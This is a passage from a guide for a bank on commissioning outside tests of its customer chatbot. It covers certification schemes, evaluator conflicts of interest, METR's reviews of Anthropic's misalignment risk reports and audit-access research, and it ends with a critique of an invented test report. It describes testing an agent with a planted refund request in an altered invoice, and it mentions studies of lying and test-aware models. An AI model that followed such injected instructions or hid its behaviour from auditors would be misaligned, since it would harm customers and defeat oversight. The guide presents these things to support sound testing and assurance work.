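The risks in the middle column also came up in a trial that Google and three Singapore government agencies began in August 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) names indirect prompt injection, such as hidden text in an upload, as the most prominent security risk. The bank's plan already includes altered invoices, so testers can add a request for a £100 refund to one of them and check the account afterwards. The agency also advises requiring approval before riskier actions and reviewing the rest afterwards if they are reversible, which fits the bank's £100 limit.

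The same trial used agents as testers. One found faults that staff had planted in government websites, and another ran safety tests on chatbots in several languages, making some errors. A testing firm may well offer the bank something similar, perhaps a powerful model that attacks the refund agent around the clock. The bank should ask how the firm contains that model, which needs the precautions in the right-hand column even though the refund agent does not.

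## What certificates and outside test reports can support

After testing, the firm gives the bank a report. The bank may also have certificates from the company that supplies the model and from a vendor whose software the bank used to build the chatbot. These documents support different claims, though managers often read them all as evidence that the chatbot is safe. The people who issued the certificates may never have read any of the chatbot's replies.

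### Four claims that buyers confuse

1. *These tests gave these results.* A test report can support this directly. If 294 of 300 replies were correct, anyone with the records can check the count.
2. *This product meets a standard.* An assessor has compared the product with a list of requirements. The list may have nothing in it about transfer limits.
3. *This organisation manages AI in an orderly way.* An auditor has examined its policies, responsibilities and records.
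4. *This system is safe enough for this use.* Someone has weighed all the evidence and decided how much harm is acceptable.

A bank can have good test results, a certified product and well-organized management, and still be wrong to release its chatbot. For example, the tests may not have included questions in Polish. A testing firm can help the bank argue that the chatbot is safe enough, but the bank has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable.

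### What the assessors examine

Five schemes come up often in sales material, and only some of them involve an assessor testing what an AI system does.

| Scheme | What it covers | Does the assessor test outputs? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | No | In use since 2023 |
| UL 3115 | An AI-based product | Mostly a review of documents | First certificates issued |
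| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the organisation behind it | Yes | Certification on sale |
| Intertek AI² | Whatever the client buys, from advice to testing | In some services | Launched in June 2025 |
| EU AI Act assessment | A high-risk AI system | Usually the provider tests its own system | Not yet compulsory |

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. They might ask who approved the risk assessment, but they do not grade the chatbot's replies. The bank could record that the chatbot gives the wrong fee 5% of the time, accept that risk through the proper process and keep its certificate. The certificate is still useful to a tester, because a well-run supplier should be able to find out which model snapshot was live on a given day.

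UL Solutions, an American company best known for certifying electrical goods, certifies products under UL 3115. At the launch, it promised "testing and assessments" of qualities such as robustness, fairness and security. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI*, an interview from May 2026, its chief scientist, Robert Slone, said the company was working entirely from documents that customers submit and doing no physical testing. A buyer could easily miss this. For example, the trade publication that reported the first certificates, for systems that manage power and cooling, used the headline *UL Solutions Issues First Certifications Under AI Safety Testing Service*.

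UL Solutions assessed a control component from the energy company Qcells by matching the company's evidence to the requirements, auditing whether staff followed the documented process, and watching a demonstration. The demonstration shows that the product worked in the cases the assessor saw, which may be the easy ones. According to Slone, a certificate applies to one version and one use at one point in time, and does not mean the product is free of risk.

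Certification to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does involve testing an agent's behaviour. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, AIUC first helps the client fix gaps in its policies and software. It then tests the agent for hallucinations, prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and harmful output, and an audit determines whether the client conforms to the standard. The Cloud Security Alliance says certification includes quarterly red teaming, and it lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 trustmark to their entries in its public registry. One seller is BSI, the British standards body, which offers it as the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

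Of the five schemes, AIUC-1 is the closest match for the bank's refund agent, because a duplicate payment is an unsafe tool call. The bank would also need the test report behind the certificate, because the certificate alone would not give a failure rate or show that anyone had tested what happens when the payment system is slow. The bank should also ask which edition of AIUC-1 the auditor used, since PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* notes that AIUC updates the standard every quarter.

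Intertek (2025), a large inspection and testing company, announced Intertek AI² as the first "independent end-to-end AI assurance programme". Its services include setting up a client's governance, writing technical documentation, red teaming, bias testing and independent checks of performance. The announcement gives no pass mark. A client could buy Intertek AI² without anyone testing its system, so a buyer who sees the name in a proposal should ask which services the vendor bought.

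### Assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the market. High-risk uses include recruitment and judging people's creditworthiness. A bank's chatbot that answers questions about accounts would probably not be high-risk, even if the bank had EU customers, but a system that helped decide who gets a loan would be.

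Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own quality management and technical documentation. They must test each system against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, but no outsider has to repeat those tests. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, which must run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body too.

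None of this is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had the necessary standards and guidelines before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the same amendments also prohibit more uses of AI and give the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

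If a vendor advertises a high-risk system as "certified under the EU AI Act" in December 2026, the bank should ask who certified it and against what.

### Who pays, and what else they buy

The bank commissions and pays for its own test and relies on the result, so it benefits from learning about problems early. A vendor that pays for a test to show buyers the report wants a favorable result. It can choose which features the test covers, and it can hire three firms and show only the best report.

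The tester may also have other business with the client. Applause's *Generative AI Testing Services That Go Beyond the Lab* says the company has "no stake in any model, platform or outcome". The same page offers help with fine-tuning models, and Applause also sells training data.

Applause's sales of training data are a reason for concern, because if it tested a model trained on that data, a bad result could reflect on its own work. It could also lose money. If a client spent £2 million a year on training data and £40,000 on tests, an honest report that blamed the data could cost Applause far more than the testing contract is worth.

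Applause would probably reply that it owns no model and gains nothing if one developer's model beats another's. It could add that its clients pay it to find failures before their customers do, and that a testing company known for flattery would soon lose business. That is a good answer when a bank asks Applause to compare two models and Applause has worked on neither. It is much weaker for a model that Applause helped train, where the claim of "no stake in any outcome" is too strong. The bank can ask for a signed statement of all the work the firm has done on the model under test, and hire another firm if the list is long.

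Selling repairs causes a similar problem, because a firm that designed a filter may be slow to report that it doesn't work. AIUC helps clients close gaps and also runs the technical tests. The final audit can be separate, and the audit firm Schellman states that it acts only as an assessor and gives no advice. This makes the verdict more independent, but the auditor may still rely on tests by a company that helped with the repairs. A buyer should ask whether the auditor chose or repeated any of those tests. AIUC also has an incentive to find faults, because it works in insurance, and an insurer loses money when an agent it covers goes wrong.

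In the largest example, Anthropic announced on 18 September that staff from Accenture, an IT services group, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or from governments. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

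A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it would find it harder to give up a tool that so many of its engineers use. Anthropic's openness about the arrangement lets outsiders judge the conflict of interest but does not remove it.

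#### Scope and publication

A client can also limit a test by deciding what it covers and who may read the results. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was limited in both ways. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the three investigators could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The attack also did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier model law, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

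The bank's contract should let the testing firm investigate unexpected results, as the test plan already does. It should also let the firm state in writing if the bank has removed a finding from the published version of the report. The bank can reasonably keep the details of an unrepaired weakness secret. But if it publishes the pass rate and hides the failures, the firm should be free to object.

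### What auditors and factory inspectors learned

Accountants have struggled with the same conflicts for much longer. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it. After Enron collapsed, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would stop a firm from evaluating any model it had repaired or supplied with training data.

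A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence, because researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, then measured the effect. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors gave far fewer false passes, and the factories went on to pollute less.

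The experiment supports Anthropic's preference for pooled funding, though it made several changes at once, and the funding may not have been the most important. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than a chatbot's replies, since two inspectors with good instruments should get similar readings. The bank can still have the grades checked with little effort. If the testing firm hands over all the replies with its grades, someone with no connection to the firm can regrade 50 of them in under two hours.

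### How much the evaluator can see

In a black-box test, the tester sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Testers who type questions into the bank's chat window can measure how often the chatbot misstates the transfer limit. But they need the logs in the bank's test plan to see whether the application fetched another customer's balance and left it out of the reply.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors benefit from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make, and their level of access to the audited model. The lowest level provided only the model's answers. Higher levels added its probabilities or scores, and then its internal layers one by one.

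The value of access depended on the task. An auditor estimating how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people gained more from extra queries and a larger network than from seeing inside the classifiers. Internal access was decisive for detecting a developer who had swapped a model's real response for its response to a different input. When the task was detecting lies by four large language models, most of the improvement came from the first internal layer the auditor could see. More access did not always help with kinds of lie that were not in the training examples.

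These were laboratory tasks, and most of the audited models were tiny, so the results are only a rough guide for a bank. They suggest that the bank should pay for more test questions if it wants to know how often the chatbot is wrong about fees. More questions would help much less if the bank suspected a supplier of hiding how the model really behaves, or if the model could recognise a test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

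METR's work with Anthropic shows what an evaluator can conclude from a developer's confidential information. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued in eight claims that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

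METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

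A sales claim that "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate for July but would leave out the most important parts, including that the conclusion depends on limited capability and may not apply to the next model. The review is also strong evidence for giving outside reviewers access to more than the public version, because people who had read only that version would have thought the monitoring was better than it was.

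Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed someone else's evidence and ran no new tests. A firm that has collected 1,400 replies from the bank's chatbot has direct evidence of how often the chatbot is wrong, which their review could not have supplied. But the firm knows much less than they do about the model's developer, and it could not tell the bank whether Anthropic's monitoring works.

METR's access has varied between reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it. METR published its original and updated reviews together, so readers can see what changed. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section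 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, it had extensive non-public data. It again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This time it also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, a right every client should offer a tester.

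Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force it to step aside. The argument about authority is stronger. METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but they all came from reviews that Anthropic allowed. A regulator could insist on a review that the company did not want.

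### Levels of assurance, and where a QA firm fits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that build the most advanced models, which would make it easier to see how thorough each audit was. The levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level means readers can be more confident in the auditor's conclusions about the company, whether good or bad.

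A QA outsourcing firm could do much of the work at the lowest level. It already knows how to run agreed tests, reproduce failures, and check that the version it tested is the one on sale. It would need to hire specialists in subjects such as biological weapons and in judging whether a model had recognised the tests.

At the highest level, the auditor has to find out whether a company has shown it the real model and the complete logs. This takes deep access, people who understand how the company trains its models, and security good enough to protect the company's secrets. The evaluation services that QualityAI and Applause advertise fall far short of this. Accenture shows how a general firm might reach this level, since Faculty, its specialist AI business, leads the work at Anthropic. But the partnership is a few months old, and an appointment does not show that the evaluators will do the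 job well.

The bank does not need an audit of this kind for a chatbot, but its test report can show, as such an audit does, how much the tester took on trust. The report could mark each conclusion as *tested*, *checked against records* or *stated by the client*. "The link to account records returns only the logged-in customer's data" should be marked *tested*. "The supplier does not train its models on the bank's prompts" will probably be marked *stated by the client*, because the testing firm has no way to check it.

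### A checklist, with a report to try it on

Here is an invented summary of a test of the bank's chatbot.

> We tested the chatbot from 5 to 16 October 2026, using the latest version of the model. We asked 1,000 questions about accounts, fees and transfers, 900 in English and 100 in Polish. The chatbot answered 98.6% correctly, above the 98% target. An LLM judge graded every reply, and our staff confirmed each failure it found. We red-teamed the chatbot through the chat window and found no critical weaknesses. Our methods align with ISO/IEC 42119. We conclude that the chatbot is safe for release.

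An appendix lists the 14 wrong answers, of which eight were in English and six in Polish.

| Item | What to look for | In this report |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Dated model snapshot, instructions, documents and settings | Only "the latest version", which may have changed since |
| Scope | The features, languages and kinds of customer tested | Three subjects and two languages |
| Inputs | Where the questions came from and how testers chose them | Only the number of questions |
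| Graders | Who graded, how often they were wrong, and how often they disagreed | A judge with no error rate, and staff who read only the replies it failed |
| Uncertainty | A range for each result | None |
| Access | What testers could see, and how long they spent | The chat window, with no logs and no hours for the red teaming |
| Conflicts | Who paid, and what else the firm sells to the client or its suppliers | Nothing |
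| Expiry | The date or change that ends the result's validity | Nothing |
| Exclusions | What the firm did not test | Nothing, although the summary mentions no uploads, long conversations or customers in trouble |

The bank can work out some of the missing figures. With 14 failures in 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.8% to 2.3%, assuming the questions were independent and typical of what customers ask. The true rate could be above the 2% limit. If the bank had used the stricter contract term, which allows 12 failures in 1,000, the chatbot would have failed.

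The average also doesn't show how much worse the chatbot did in Polish. It was wrong in 0.9% of English replies and 6% of Polish ones, with an interval of about 2.8% to 12.5% for Polish. Even the lower end is above the bank's limit, which applies to each language separately.

The real failure figures may be higher, because nobody looked for failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the 14 confirmed ones suggest a total of 17 or 18. The reference to ISO/IEC 42119 does not help, since the standard's parts on red teaming and text generation are unfinished.

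On this evidence, the firm could defend a much narrower conclusion:

> In October 2026, the chatbot wrongly answered at least eight of 900 questions in English and at least six of 100 in Polish. The Polish result does not meet the bank's threshold. We did not record the model snapshot, and we did not test uploads, long conversations or the link to account records.

The bank should hold back the Polish version. Before it decides about the English version, it should ask the firm where the 900 questions came from, have people grade a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, and find out whether the October snapshot is still available.
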